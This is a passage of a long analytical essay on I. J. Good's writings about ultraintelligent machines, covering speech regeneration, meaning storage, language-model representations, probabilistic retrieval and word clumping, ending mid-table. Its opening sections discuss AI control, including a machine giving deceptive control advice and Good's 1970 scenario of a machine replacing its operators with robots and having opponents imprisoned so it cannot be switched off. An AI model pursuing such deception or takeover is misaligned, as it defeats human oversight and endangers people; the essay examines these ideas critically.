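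The condition need not be circular, because "docile" can mean something other than "under control". A machine might answer honestly today and still be uncontrollable next year. The harder problem is knowing whether to believe the answer, since a machine that wanted to escape control could offer a convincing method that didn't work. To trust the answer, people would already need to know that the machine was docile, and they are asking because they don't know how to ensure its behaviour.

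People might be able to check a method for controlling the machine without trusting the machine, just as mathematicians can often follow a proof they could never have found. But the method might depend on facts about the machine that only the machine understands. Good doesn't discuss either possibility.

People also have to make the machine docile in the first place, without its help. That is an invention too, so the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention they need to make only if they have already solved part of the control problem. Good repeats the claim about the last invention in the paper's conclusions but omits the condition that the machine be docile.

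Good's condition that the machine be docile covers only the first machine, although he expects ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. Each generation would have to pass its docility on to the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* addresses this problem, arguing that if AI systems can fully build their own successors, how people secure them, monitor them and shape their behaviour becomes much more important.

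In 1959 Good had thought there might be little time to get this right. He expected no mechanical brain to be really useful until it was near a "critical size", so the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. He favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. The mathematician John von Neumann had used similar language in a 1949 lecture, quoted in the historical timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity*. He said that above a critical size, machines that build other machines could produce ever more complex ones, and that the process could become "explosive".

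In the 1962 essay, Good considered the objection that machines can't have motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated, and that machines might turn out to have feelings. The first reply is enough here, because a docile machine only has to behave in a docile way, whatever it feels.

By 1970 Good was more worried about control. In a 1951 lecture quoted in Wilks's *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), Turing had imagined keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good explained why this might fail. The machine could recommend well-paid older men as its operators, who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs, and then replace them with robots so that nobody would switch it off. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks"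 and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people should keep an eye on the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians.

This is hard to reconcile with the 1965 condition, which relies on the machine's advice to keep people safe, because in the 1970 scenario the machine takes over by giving advice. Its first few recommendations would not look disobedient, so an owner who judged its docility by its helpfulness might be quite satisfied with it until the robots arrived.

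Good also considered what would be lost if machines replaced people altogether. If machines can't be conscious, he wrote, the result would be a "zombie world", complicated but pointless, with a value of zero. He thought this preferable to many human societies, in which most people had lived in misery and the total value had been negative.

In 1982 Good still suggested that one approach was to build an ultraintelligent machine first and ask it what an ethical machine should do. He noted that 2,500 years of philosophy had not settled the question. People would then be taking moral advice from a machine before they knew whether it was ethical.

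## Communication as regeneration and the economy of storing meanings

Good expected people to teach the first ultraintelligent machine in ordinary language, so it would need a way to get from a stream of sound to something worth storing. In section 3 he describes communication as a series of stages, each replacing a noisy signal with the clean item it most probably came from. He calls this regeneration, a word engineers used for restoring the square shape of distorted electrical pulses. In section 8 he argues that meaning belongs to the same process, and that brains store meanings because this saves space.

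### From noise back to signal

Good's communication system begins with a source, usually a signal that varies over time. An encoder transforms it in a fixed way, and then noise transforms it again, unpredictably. The receiver has to work out the source from the garbled result alone. This is possible if the sources are far enough apart and the noise is mild, because the garbled signals then form a clump around each source.

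Suppose a sender transmits a binary digit by encoding 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, and the channel flips each digit with a probability of 10 per cent. A receiver who gets 110 can take the majority and read it as 1. This rule gives the wrong digit 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a digit sent only once. The repetition is a simple form of redundancy, which makes the possible sources easier to distinguish.

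The majority rule is an example of pure regeneration. It turns both 110 and 111 into a 1, although 111 is stronger evidence for a 1. If 0 and 1 were equally likely to begin with, the probability that the original digit was a 1 is 90 per cent for 110 and 99.9 per cent for 111. Probabilistic regeneration passes on these probabilities instead of a decision.

Good applies the same idea to speech. He defines a spoken word as a clump of sounds whose boundaries depend on the speaker, the listener and the context. A listener usually remembers the word and forgets exactly how it sounded. Expectations help listeners a great deal. Good mentions a well-known trick for selling speech synthesisers, which is to make the speech easy to understand by telling the audience beforehand what the machine will say.

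### "Bill" or "pill"

Suppose a listener hears "The doctor handed her a –ill", with the first consonant of the last word unclear. Based on the sound alone, the consonant is "b" with probability 0.55 and "p" with probability 0.45. The rest of the sentence favours "pill" over "bill" by 4 to 1.

If a system decides on the consonant immediately, it chooses "b". The word-recognition stage then receives a "b" and produces "bill". Context can no longer correct the choice, because the system has already discarded the "p".

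If the system carries both probabilities forward, it can combine them with the context. Treating sound and context as independent clues, and assuming that "b" and "p" were equally likely before the sound arrived, the odds on "pill" are

(0.45 / 0.55) × 4 ≈ 3.3 to 1,

which is a probability of about 0.77. The immediate decision therefore gives a word that has only a 23 per cent chance of being right.

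The word stage could try to allow for mistakes in the consonants it receives by using the average reliability of such decisions. If decisions between "b" and "p" are right 90 per cent of the time, it would start with odds of 9 to 1 on "b". The context would only reduce these odds to 9 to 4, so the answer would still be "bill". The average does not show that this particular decision was almost a toss-up.

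In a purely hierarchical system, each stage passes its finished result up to the next, and nothing comes back down. Good says it "seems certain" that such a machine can understand ordinary speech only if it passes on probabilities, because every definite decision loses information and the losses accumulate. If a system identifies each phoneme (a basic speech sound, such as "b") with 95 per cent accuracy, and its errors are independent, it has only a 13 per cent chance of getting a forty-phoneme sentence entirely right. With 99.9 per cent accuracy the chance rises to 96 per cent, but that would require people to speak with what Good calls "priggish accuracy".

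Another solution is to give up the strict hierarchy. Good notes that people often put off deciding on a phoneme until the context has helped them recognise the whole word, and then use the word to identify the phoneme.

### The cost of handling information

If decisions lose information, it may seem odd to make any before the end. An ideal listener would keep the whole waveform, use Bayes' theorem to work out the probability of every possible message, and then choose the response with the highest expected utility. Good accepts this as the rational procedure only if the listener also allows for the expected cost of handling the information, including the cost of theorising. He had written about this before, and one of the papers he cites, from 1962, asks in its title how rational a manager should be. The best procedure is then the one with the highest value of

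expected utility of the decision − expected cost of reaching it.

Regeneration reduces the second term. If a system measures a sound 8,000 times a second, as digital telephones do, it records a consonant lasting a twentieth of a second as 400 numbers. Pure regeneration replaces these with one letter, and probabilistic regeneration with two letters and a probability.

In the "pill" example, suppose getting the word right is worth one unit. Keeping both consonants raises the chance of success from 0.23 to 0.77, so it is worthwhile if the resources it uses are worth less than 0.54 units. If the sound had been "b" with probability 0.99, the same context would still have left "bill" at 96 per cent. Both methods would then have chosen "bill", so any resources used to keep the "p" would have been wasted.

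A system has to decide which candidates to keep before it knows how strongly the context will favour any of them. It might drop every candidate with a probability below 5 per cent. With two candidates, this loses the right answer only when the context would have favoured the weaker one by more than about 19 to 1. For most purposes, Good favours some compromise of this kind between pure and probabilistic regeneration. Without one, the number of possibilities can grow quickly, since twenty unclear sounds with two candidates each can make about a million sequences.

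Good's principle is sensible but incomplete. Working out how much calculation is worthwhile itself takes calculation, and the paper doesn't explain where to stop. It also gives no figures for the resources required, so a designer would have to find the right compromise by experiment.

### A hundred wordings and 10,000N associations

People often remember the meaning of what they have read long after they have forgotten the wording. Good sees this as regeneration at a higher level, in which the listener replaces a statement with its meaning, just as sounds were earlier replaced with words. He suspects that others overlooked this because they linked meaning with consciousness and metaphysics, which people do not readily associate with economy.

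To show how large the saving could be, Good imagines a brain that stores statements and has no separate representation of their meanings. Suppose each proposition has 100 wordings, each with an entirely distinct representation in the brain, and the brain associates N ordered pairs of propositions, so that thinking of the first can bring the second to mind. Each pair of propositions has 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of wordings, so the brain needs 10,000N associations between statements. If it stores meanings instead, it needs only N. It also saves a factor of 100 in storing the propositions themselves.

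Good admits that his figure of 100 wordings is "a pure guess". Even ten wordings would reduce the number of associations by a factor of 100, so the argument doesn't depend much on the exact figure. The other assumptions are more doubtful.

No brain would ever store all 10,000N associations, because nobody meets every wording. Good estimates earlier in the paper that a person can learn at most ten million statements in a lifetime. If someone had met three wordings of each proposition, a brain without meanings would need at most 9N associations, which is a manageable number, but it could not cope with any of the other 97 wordings. It would need the full 10,000N only if it had to cope with every wording. The ability to cope with new wordings seems a better reason to have meanings than the space they save.

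Different wordings can also share parts. A sentence with five choices for the subject, five for the verb and four for the object has 100 wordings, but a brain that stores the parts needs only 14 items. Good's calculation also leaves out the step from words to meaning, which a brain that stores meanings still has to perform. Take 1,000 propositions, each with 100 wordings, and 10,000 associations among the propositions. Storing every wording separately requires 100 million associations. Storing meanings requires 10,000, plus 100,000 links from wordings to meanings if the brain has to learn each link individually, in which case the total is smaller by a factor of about 900. Understanding a statement also takes work every time, and by Good's own principle that work should count too.

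The most serious problem is Good's reliance on exact equivalence. He defines a proposition here as a class of logically equivalent statements. But in the usual sense all logical truths are equivalent, from "if it is raining, it is raining" to theorems with long proofs, and a brain that stored them as one item couldn't tell them apart. He needs something closer to ordinary sameness of meaning, which doesn't divide statements into neat classes. "The room was cool" is close in meaning to "the room was chilly", "chilly" is close to "cold", and "cold" is close to "freezing", but "cool" is a poor paraphrase of "freezing". Good concedes in section 4 that strictly transitive equivalence is rare in language. Two wordings can also state the same fact but lead to different thoughts, as "half full" and "half empty" do.

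A brain therefore has to merge wordings approximately and keep some of the differences. Good can allow for this, because he thinks recall mixes pure and probabilistic regeneration. Keeping them makes the saving smaller. If each proposition came in five shades of meaning, all with separate associations, the brain would need 25N associations, still 400 times fewer than 10,000N.

### Shared representations in language models

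Language models are neural networks that learn to predict text without being instructed to store meanings. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called representations. Researchers can compare the representations of two sentences to see whether the model treats their wordings as equivalent.

To a considerable extent, a language model's representations do capture meaning separately from wording. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in these representations that stay stable when a text is reworded without changing its meaning. They also hold for styles of paraphrase that weren't used to find them. But the same representations also keep information about the wording, including its vocabulary, syntax and style. According to *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026), it is still unclear where in a model the stable representations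 emerge.

Translations are closer to Good's "entirely distinct" wordings, since a sentence and its translation may have no words in common. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) found that equivalent inputs in different languages have similar representations in a model's middle layers. Anthropic asked its model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages, and the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time. When researchers replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in French and Chinese too. This is stronger evidence than similar representations alone, because it shows that the model uses the shared features to produce its answer.

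However, the sharing is incomplete. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) describes models as keeping language-specific information alongside the shared structure, with weaker sharing for languages that have little training text. Similarity scores can also mislead. *Double Trouble* (2026) shows that two models can agree closely on 3,000 common English words but disagree on 1,000 other concepts.

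Good's argument is about storage, and similar representations don't prove that a model stores a fact only once. A better test is to teach the model a fact in one language and ask for it in another. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, did this with people's dates and places of birth and death, using invented languages and very small models, typically of about two million parameters. All the models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language in which they had learned them, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40 to 100 per cent. Facts carried over only when a model had formed a unified representation of the two languages early in training. Otherwise it formed separate ones, much like the wasteful brain Good imagined as the alternative.

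Whether a model formed shared representations of the languages depended largely on the training data. Separate representations were more likely when the languages were easy to tell apart and when knowing the language helped to predict the answer, for example because some cities appeared more often in one language. When Blum and colleagues added examples to even out these frequencies, facts transferred better between the languages, even if no fact appeared in both.

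Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, used real languages and found that some knowledge transferred from English to Persian, but most did not. They took a model trained on English and trained it further on Persian text, after removing every sentence that mentioned the subjects of 500 test facts. They then tested whether the model could pick the right answer from five plausible ones. Of the facts it got right in English, it also got 39.9 per cent right in Persian. The figure was 59.7 per cent when the Persian text was left intact and 27.5 per cent for a model with no Persian training.

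This doesn't show that the model stored the facts separately for each language, because it had never seen the subjects' names in Persian script and may not have recognised them. When Oji and colleagues put the names back in neutral sentences, the result was slightly worse, at 35.6 per cent, possibly because the sentences were repetitive. They tested only one pair of languages, on a small model with 572 million parameters.

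Anthropic found that larger models have more shared circuitry, which is awkward for Good's explanation. If models shared representations because they were short of space, one would expect the smallest to share the most. Larger models also learn more, so they may be just as short of space, but the results of Blum and colleagues suggest that the statistics of the training text matter a great deal. Sharing may arise mainly because it helps a model predict text it has never seen, and saving space may be a by-product.

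Good also expected one stored meaning to serve many associations. In July 2026 Anthropic described a set of internal patterns in Claude that work this way. Once the pattern for "France" is active, the model can use it to retrieve the country's capital, currency or continent. But when researchers blocked these patterns, the model could still recall simple facts, so it must have other ways of recalling them.

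The evidence on brains is less direct. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) used models each trained on only one language to compare three groups of people, who heard the same story in different languages. The results suggest that the listeners' brains represented the story in partly the same way. But Good's argument is about how many copies of a meaning a single brain stores, and a trilingual person's brain could resemble those of each group while storing every meaning three times.

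## Recall treated as the statistical retrieval of documents

Good regarded storage as the easier part of memory. A machine of the early 1960s could already hold the ten million statements a person might learn in a lifetime. He thought the "near magic" of human memory lay in finding the right statement. In section 5 he compares recall with document retrieval in detail.

### Clues and index terms

Good compares recall to retrieving a document from a library. Someone trying to remember an actor's name might start from a film, a decade and a moustache. These clues correspond to index terms, the words a library customer offers, and the name corresponds to the document. The clues need to be relevant, numerous, independent and specific enough (a moustache alone fits too many actors). For people they should also be vivid, but Good drops this requirement for a fully mechanised library. Good (1959)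 had already likened the brain to superimposed coding, a way of recording several index terms as overlapping patterns of holes in one punched card.

The analogy covers only long-term recall. Repeating a sentence one has just heard is like retrieving a document already in one's hands, and meaning apparently matters little at that stage. Good cites experiments by Miller and Selfridge in which people could repeat up to fifty words of nonsense about as well as real prose, provided each word was likely to follow the previous five.

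Good also explains why people often feel certain of a memory that was very hard to find. Once recalled, the actor's name brings back his voice and two more films, clues the person hadn't thought to use. These multiply the odds that the name is right. A wrong name brings back wrong clues, which can block the right name for some seconds, or longer if the person panics.

The extra clues that come with a recalled name, such as an actor's voice and films, are evidence for the name only if the person can check them against something besides the memory that supplied them. A wrong name also comes with such clues. Good's account explains why people feel certain better than it explains why they are so often right.

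### A circuit for every document

Good imagines a library in which every document has its own circuit of resonating filters. The system sends the customer's terms to all the circuits at once, like asking a theatre audience whether there is a doctor in the house. Each circuit feeds energy back to a master control, and the system first retrieves the document whose circuit returns the most power. If that document doesn't fully satisfy the customer, the control disconnects its circuit and repeats the search. Good suggests that the brain's master control could be the centrencephalic system, a partly hypothetical central region proposed by the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield.

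Ideally the documents would be retrieved in order of probability, with the most probable first. The search would end after ten documents or once their probabilities added up to more than 0.95, whichever came first. If the best candidates had probabilities of 0.6, 0.25, 0.08 and 0.04, it would end after four, with a total of 0.97. If the best ten had probabilities of 0.03 each, it would end after ten, with a total of 0.3. Good would adjust both thresholds to the importance of the search.

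Adding the probabilities makes sense only if each search has exactly one right answer. Good ensures this by counting a customer satisfied by two documents as two successful requests and leaving out failed requests. The 0.95 is therefore the chance of having found the right document if the library has it. A customer whose book isn't there would still get up to ten suggestions. People can often tell at once that they have never known a name. Good's stopping rule doesn't allow for this, although a weak response from every circuit might serve as a warning.

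### Does the brain search in parallel?

Good thinks it "virtually certain" that human recall uses a parallel search of this kind, mainly because nerve signals are slow. Even at the generous rate of one statement per millisecond, checking ten million statements one at a time would take nearly three hours.

Neurons are too slow for the brain to go through memories one by one, but a serial search can skip most of them. If each step halves the remaining possibilities, 24 steps can search ten million items, which takes about a quarter of a second at ten milliseconds a step. The brain would have to keep its memories in a suitable order, which is hard when the clues can be as different as a film and a moustache. Parallel search is still more plausible, but the speed of neurons doesn't prove that the brain uses it.

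Good allows that the search may be partly serial, since less familiar memories take longer to recall. He suggests that these memories need a greater weight of clues before they resonate strongly enough.

He finds further support in Zipf's law, according to which the rth commonest word in a language is about r times rarer than the commonest. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot had explained the law by supposing that language conveys as much information as possible for a given average effort. If the rth word takes effort c(r), the best frequencies have the form

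frequency of word r ∝ e^(−b × c(r)),

where b is a constant. If effort grows as log r, the frequency is proportional to 1/r^b, which is Zipf's law when b is close to 1. If effort grows as r, the frequency falls by the same factor from each word to the next. Should the second word then be half as common as the first, the twentieth would be about 500,000 times rarer than the first, where Zipf's law makes it 20 times rarer. Good considers log r reasonable for a parallel search, whereas a serial search would take effort roughly proportional to r.

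This is weak evidence, because a serial search by halving also takes about log r steps. The effort could also lie in saying the word. There are few short words and very many long ones, so length grows roughly as log r even if finding the word takes no effort. Random typing, which involves no search, also comes close to Zipf's law. With 26 letters and a space bar, all equally likely, each word is 1/27 as frequent as a word one letter shorter, but there are 26 times as many words of the greater length. Frequency is therefore almost exactly inversely proportional to rank.

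Good's theory contains a better reason for log r, which he doesn't make explicit. If the rth most common word starts with a probability 1/r that of the most common word, the clues must supply log r more information for it to reach the same final probability. But this reasoning assumes Zipf's law, so it can't help explain the law.

### The statistical dictionary

Good wants the theory to cover more than libraries, and he describes an ideal "statistical dictionary" for naming things and interpreting words. It would list P(W | O), the probability that a speaker uses word W to refer to object O, and P(O | W), the probability that a speaker who uses W means O. A dictionary maker could estimate both by reading texts and counting how often each word refers to each object.

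Suppose the texts mention the edge of a river 40 times, 10 times as "bank" and 30 times as "shore", and mention a financial bank 60 times, always as "bank". The probability of "bank" given a river's edge is 10/40, or 0.25. The probability of a river's edge given "bank" is 10/70, or about 0.14. Ordinary dictionaries give rough values for the first kind of probability when they mark a word as "rare".

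The counting is easy, but the dictionary maker has to understand the texts first, an ability a machine would lack. Good therefore starts with a baby, who becomes familiar with objects and speech sounds together and then associates them by implicit statistical inference. For the baby, a word is at first a property of the object, like its smell, and saying it makes events involving the object more likely. Words thus act as index terms for retrieving things. Good finds the baby's first familiarity with the world more remarkable than anything that comes later, and concludes that building a machine with the intelligence of an ape would be most of the struggle.

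### Adding up the clues

For several index terms, Bayes' theorem gives

P(D | W₁·W₂) = P(D) × P(W₁·W₂ | D) / P(W₁·W₂),

where the dot means "and". The fraction is the association factor for the two terms together. For m terms, taking logarithms turns this factor into mutual information and gives Good's equation 5.1:

log P(D | W₁·…·Wₘ) = log P(D) + I(D : W₁·…·Wₘ).

This is always true, but it is of little use by itself, because few libraries have records of enough requests with exactly those terms. But if the terms are independent, both over all requests and among the requests for D, the numerator and the denominator split into separate factors for each term. This gives equation 5.3:

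log P(D | W₁·…·Wₘ) = log P(D) + I(D : W₁) + … + I(D : Wₘ).

Take a library with records of 10,000 successful requests, 100 of them for a book on volcanoes. The book's prior probability is 0.01. Customers offered "lava" in 500 requests, of which 40 ended with the book, so "lava" multiplies the probability by 8. They offered "geology" in 1,000 requests, of which 50 ended with the book, so "geology" multiplies it by 5. If the terms are independent in both senses, a customer who offers both wants the book with probability

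0.01 × 8 × 5 = 0.4.

Suppose that everyone who offers "lava" also offers "geology". The two terms then occur together in 500 requests, 40 of which ended with the book, so the true probability is 0.08. As with "arch" and "vault" in the earlier library example, the second term adds no information, and the sum is five times too high.

Good calls equation 5.3 the "crude" use of Bayes' theorem. Statisticians now call much the same shortcut naive Bayes. He would accept any of three ways for a system to use the resulting probabilities. It could list the likeliest documents with their probabilities, pick the likeliest, or pick each document with a frequency equal to its probability. The third method is less accurate than always picking the likeliest. With two candidates at 0.7 and 0.3, it is right 58 per cent of the time instead of 70 per cent.

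### Interactions

To correct the sum, Good defines the interaction among the document and two terms as

I(D, W₁, W₂) = I(D : W₁) + I(D : W₂) − I(D : W₁·W₂).

The correction for a pair of terms is zero when the terms are independent. When "lava" always appears with "geology", it is 3 + 2.32 − 3 = 2.32 bits, the whole contribution of "geology". It can also be negative. If only 50 requests contained both terms and 40 of them ended with the book, the true probability would be 0.8, and the pair would be worth one bit more than the two terms added separately.

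With more terms there are also interactions among the document and three terms, four terms and so on. The full series, Good's equation 5.6, alternates in sign:

log P(D | W₁·…·Wₘ) = log P(D) + Σ I(D : Wᵣ) − Σ I(D, Wᵣ, Wₛ) + Σ I(D, Wᵣ, Wₛ, Wₜ) − …

The sums run over all the terms offered, all pairs of them, all triples and so on. The complete series is exact, but nobody could estimate all of it. A vocabulary of 30,000 words has 450 million pairs and about 4.5 trillion triples, and each would need an estimate for every document. Good suggests that people may use only the first few terms of the series, and that this could be one reason their recall and judgements of probability aren't fully rational. An ultraintelligent machine with a fast computer might use more of the series.

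Good writes that cutting the series off later and later will "presumably" give better and better approximations. This can fail badly when terms overlap. Suppose five terms always occur together and each is worth 3 bits, so the right total is also 3. Adding the separate contributions gives 15 bits. Correcting for pairs changes the total to −15, for triples to 15, for groups of four to 0, and for all five to 3. A system that stopped after the pairs would be less accurate than one that ignored interactions altogether.

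Another approach is to keep the form of the sum but choose the numbers in it for the best results. A linear discriminant gives each document the score

a + b₁ε₁ + b₂ε₂ + …,

where ε is 1 for a term that is present and 0 for a term that isn't. The simplest perceptrons used scores of this kind. Good reports a claim that they often do much better than the crude use of Bayes' theorem, and the volcano book shows how they could. If "geology" counts for its full 2.32 bits and "lava" only for the 0.68 bits it adds, the score for both gives the correct 0.08.

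A quadratic discriminant adds a coefficient for each pair of terms. Good's example is chess programs, which have to allow for the special advantage of having both bishops. He warns that even a cubic discriminant might have too many coefficients to optimise. He proposes that groups of neurons store the interactions between terms in the brain.

### What the customer leaves out

The probabilities have to come from records of requests. A table with a yes or no for every index term and a separate entry for every document would be impractically large, because even 100 terms have about 10³⁰ combinations of yes and no. Good also recognises that it would be a mistake to enter "no" for every term a customer leaves out. A customer who offers "geology" and doesn't mention "lava" hasn't said that lava is irrelevant. A "no" would be right only if the library had presented the whole vocabulary as a list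 to tick. Good therefore counts the request towards a marginal total, which covers every combination containing "geology", whatever the entries for the other terms.

A term that a customer leaves out can still be evidence, though. When "lava" always comes with "geology", 50 of the 1,000 customers who offered "geology", or 5 per cent, wanted the volcano book. But of the 500 who offered "geology" without "lava", only 10, or 2 per cent, wanted it. The lower figure is the better estimate for a customer who omits "lava", if that customer chooses terms as the others did. Good's marginal totals are easier to estimate than figures for exact combinations, but they don't take omitted terms into account.

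Most combinations will never occur in the records. To estimate their probabilities, Good proposes the principle of maximum entropy. One chooses the table of probabilities p with the largest value of −Σ p log p among all tables that agree with the known totals. In effect, one assumes as much independence as the totals allow.

Suppose the library has data on how often each term occurs with the volcano book but not on how often the terms occur together. Under maximum entropy, the terms are independent both among the 100 requests for the book and among the 9,900 others. Both terms then occur in 20 requests for the book and about 44 others, so the probability that a request with both terms is for the book is 0.31. Equation 5.3 gives 0.4 because it also assumes independence over all 10,000 requests, which leaves only 30 others with both terms.

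Good had proved in 1963 that if one knows all the totals for pairs, for instance, maximum entropy sets every interaction among three or more events to zero. This theorem does not directly justify cutting off equation 5.6, because it concerns interactions "of the second kind", which are calculated from the full table, including cases where terms are absent. Equation 5.6 uses interactions of the first kind, which are calculated only from totals in which the terms are present. In the maximum-entropy version of the volcano example, the interaction of the second kind is zero and that of the first kind is 0.36 bits. Good acknowledges that nobody had investigated whether a similar justification existed for other kinds.

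Good expected the calculation to be impractical for a library, even on an ultraparallel machine, but thought it might be feasible for recognising printed characters or phonemes. Sorting words into clumps would make the table smaller.

### Maron and Kuhns's probabilistic index

Good says that M. E. Maron and J. L. Kuhns suggested statistical indexing independently of him and treated it in more detail. Maron dated his first internal paper on it August 1958, according to a recollection in *1959*, a history page from the British Computer Society's information retrieval group (BCS IRSG). That December, in *Speculations Concerning Information Retrieval*, a report for IBM, Good (1958) reviewed measures of relevance for a possible general theory.

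Libraries at the time usually treated an index term as either applying to a document or not. The motive for probabilistic indexing, according to Maron (2008), in *An Historical Note on the Origins of Probabilistic Indexing*, was to replace this two-valued thinking. The fullest early account is by Maron, Kuhns and Ray (1959), in *Probabilistic Indexing*, a report from the Ramo-Wooldridge company in Los Angeles. They had an indexer give each term a weight between 0 and 1, as an estimate of the probability that someone who wanted the document would ask for it by that term. The computer then ranked documents by

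P(D) × P(W | D),

where P(D) is the document's popularity. If "lava" has a weight of 0.8 for one book and 0.4 for another that is four times as popular, the second book comes first.

Maron and colleagues compared the indexer to a noisy channel, where documents are the messages sent and index terms are the messages received. This is close to Good's picture of a listener working back from a sound to a word. They also had to combine terms, so they multiplied the weights as if the terms were independent among requests for the same document. They didn't need independence over all requests, because P(W₁·W₂) is the same for every document and can't affect the ranking. They knew that the terms tended to occur together, so they tried a formula that assumed the greatest possible overlap, but it worked less well.

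For their main test, they picked documents at random and wrote a question answered by each one. Test subjects turned the questions into 40 library requests, which retrieved 379 documents and found the "answer document" in 27 cases. Someone reading down each ranked list until the answer document appeared, or to the end if it never did, would have read 181 documents in total. If the same lists had been in random order, the expected total was 235. Readers also graded 69 of the documents. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.81 for those graded "very relevant" to 0.18 for those graded "irrelevant".

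These results support the indexers' weights but not the prior probabilities, because the reading comparison treated all documents as equally popular. Also, the questions came from the documents themselves, which may have made the searches easier than real ones. Ranking couldn't help in the 13 cases where the answer document wasn't on the list. When Maron and colleagues had the computer add the most closely associated terms to each request, the number of answers found rose from 27 to 32 or 33, depending on the measure of association.

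The journal version, Maron and Kuhns's *On Relevance, Probabilistic Indexing and Information Retrieval* (1960), described a request as a "clue" from which the system infers what the user needs. Here the library works like a memory, the reverse of Good's analogy. Thompson's *Looking back* (2008) calls their paper the first to take a probabilistic approach to retrieval and perhaps the first on ranked retrieval.

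The approach took decades to spread. Queries that join words by "and", "or" and "not" were still common when Salton (1986) described text retrieval systems. Harman, in *Information Retrieval*, a history of the field up to 2000, attributes the slow progress to a lack of computing power and machine-readable text, and says the field was flourishing by the 1990s. Later researchers made ranking by probability of relevance a general principle and estimated the probabilities from users' judgements of relevance, roughly the kind of record Good had asked for. Searches now normally return ranked lists, including many of the searches that supply documents to language models.

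The success of ranked retrieval shows that adding up uncertain clues is a good way to find things, but it doesn't show that brains work this way. This success also weakens the case for Good's resonating circuits. Good describes a serial alternative, in which a computer keeps a list of associations for each word and compares the lists for the words it receives. He thought this method was slow, and less promising than a neural network for ordinary language, where words are highly interdependent. But search engines work largely from lists of this kind, and rank millions of documents without a separate circuit for each.

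## Grouping words and documents to estimate unseen associations

A retrieval system that adds up clues needs to know how strongly each pair of items is associated. Good thought it impractical to collect enough text to estimate this by counting for all 450 million pairs in a 30,000-word vocabulary. A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a collection contains ten million sentences of twenty words each, word frequencies follow Zipf's law, and words occur independently of one another. The 10,000th most common word then makes up about one word in 109,000. Two words of about that rank would be expected to appear together in only 0.3 sentences in the whole collection, and almost 200 million of the pairs consist of even rarer words.

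Turing's formula for events that have never occurred helps only a little. Suppose a sample of a million word pairs contains 500,000 different pairs, 300,000 of which appear once. The formula gives the unseen pairs a total probability of 0.3. Divided equally among 449.5 million unseen pairs, this is about 1 in 1.5 billion each. But because every unseen pair gets the same estimate, "ferry" and "fare" look no more closely associated than "ferry" and "trombone".

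Good uses "ferry" and "fare" to show how people do better. Someone who has never met the two words together can still tell that they belong together in the same way as "bus" and "fare". If "fare" is 50 times as probable in a sentence that contains "bus", one could reasonably assume that it is also 50 times as probable in a sentence that contains "ferry". The estimate uses the association factor for "bus", not its frequency, so it doesn't matter that people mention ferries less often than buses.

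The "conditional probability" machines designed by A. M. Uttley, a British researcher on neural computing, relied only on observed frequencies. Good thought that sorting words into clumps could improve these machines. Two words can be associated because both often occur with a third word, or with members of the same clump, even if they never occur together. But a machine that treats ferries as buses will also wrongly infer that ferries have wheels. How much the machine should infer about a word from the rest of its clump depends on how finely it divides the clumps.

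### Clumps at Cambridge

Good had been writing about clumps since 1958. He also cites several members of the Cambridge Language Research Unit, a group in England that worked on machine translation and retrieval. They include Roger Needham; A. F. Parker-Rhodes, who wrote notes on a "theory of clumps" in 1959; and Karen Spärck Jones, who worked on classifying words by meaning. Masterman, who founded the unit, lists clumps among its six main fields of interest (Masterman 1970).

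The unit needed automatic grouping because its retrieval system took too much work to maintain. In *Applications of the Theory of Clumps* (1965), Needham reports that each index term had a punched card, and that people arranged the terms by hand in a network of broader and narrower ones. If a request found nothing, the searcher could replace a term with related ones. The unit wanted a computer to find groups of terms that could replace one another.

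Needham defined a clump as a set of objects in which each member's total resemblance to the other members is greater than its total resemblance to outsiders. Each outsider must also resemble the other outsiders more, in total, than it resembles the members. Because the definition uses totals, one faulty entry doesn't destroy a clump, though it could under stricter definitions. The program started with the objects divided into two groups and moved misfits to the other group until none remained, but often all the objects ended up in one group. Even when the program worked, Needham couldn't tell whether it had found all the clumps.

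Good called the study of clumps "botryology", from the Greek for a bunch of grapes. He distinguished it from statisticians' work on "clusters", which mostly concerned points in ordinary geometric space and used more orthodox methods. Clumps could overlap, and he regarded botryology as partly an experimental science.

### The clumping algorithm

The method Good proposed is closest to Needham's, as he acknowledges. But Needham started from a square table of how often index terms occur together, whereas Good starts from a table of how often each word occurs in each document. He suggests that the same method could classify diseases, with symptoms in place of words and patients in place of documents. It works as follows:

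1. Replace each frequency f with log(f + k), where k is a constant smaller than 1.
2. Balance the table by subtracting each row's average from that row and then each column's average from that column. Every row and column now adds up to zero. Call the result B.
3. Give each word a value of +1 or –1, perhaps at random, and call this list x. Score each document by adding its entries for the +1 words and subtracting those for the –1 words. Documents with positive scores get +1 and those with negative scores get –1. In symbols, y = sgn(B′x), where B′ is B with its rows and columns exchanged.
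4. Score the words from the documents in the same way, so that x = sgn(By). Keep alternating until the total score, x′By, is the same twice running.
5. The +1 words form one clump and the –1 words another, each with a matching clump of documents. Cut out the part of the table that belongs to each clump, balance it again and split it again, until the clumps are small enough.

Logarithms suit a method that works by addition, because a sum of log-frequencies is a log-likelihood. The constant k is needed because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Balancing corrects for common words and long documents. It also prevents the collapse that troubled Needham, where everything ends up on one side because that always gives the highest total when no resemblance is negative. In a balanced table, giving every word +1 makes each document's score zero, so putting all the words together gains nothing.

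The table below covers four invented documents. Each cell gives a frequency and, in brackets, its value in B, calculated with k = 1/3 and base-2 logarithms.

| Word | Bus guide | Ferry guide | Bread recipe | Cake recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bus | 1 (1.5) | 0 (–0.5) | 0 (–0.5) | 0 (–0.5) |
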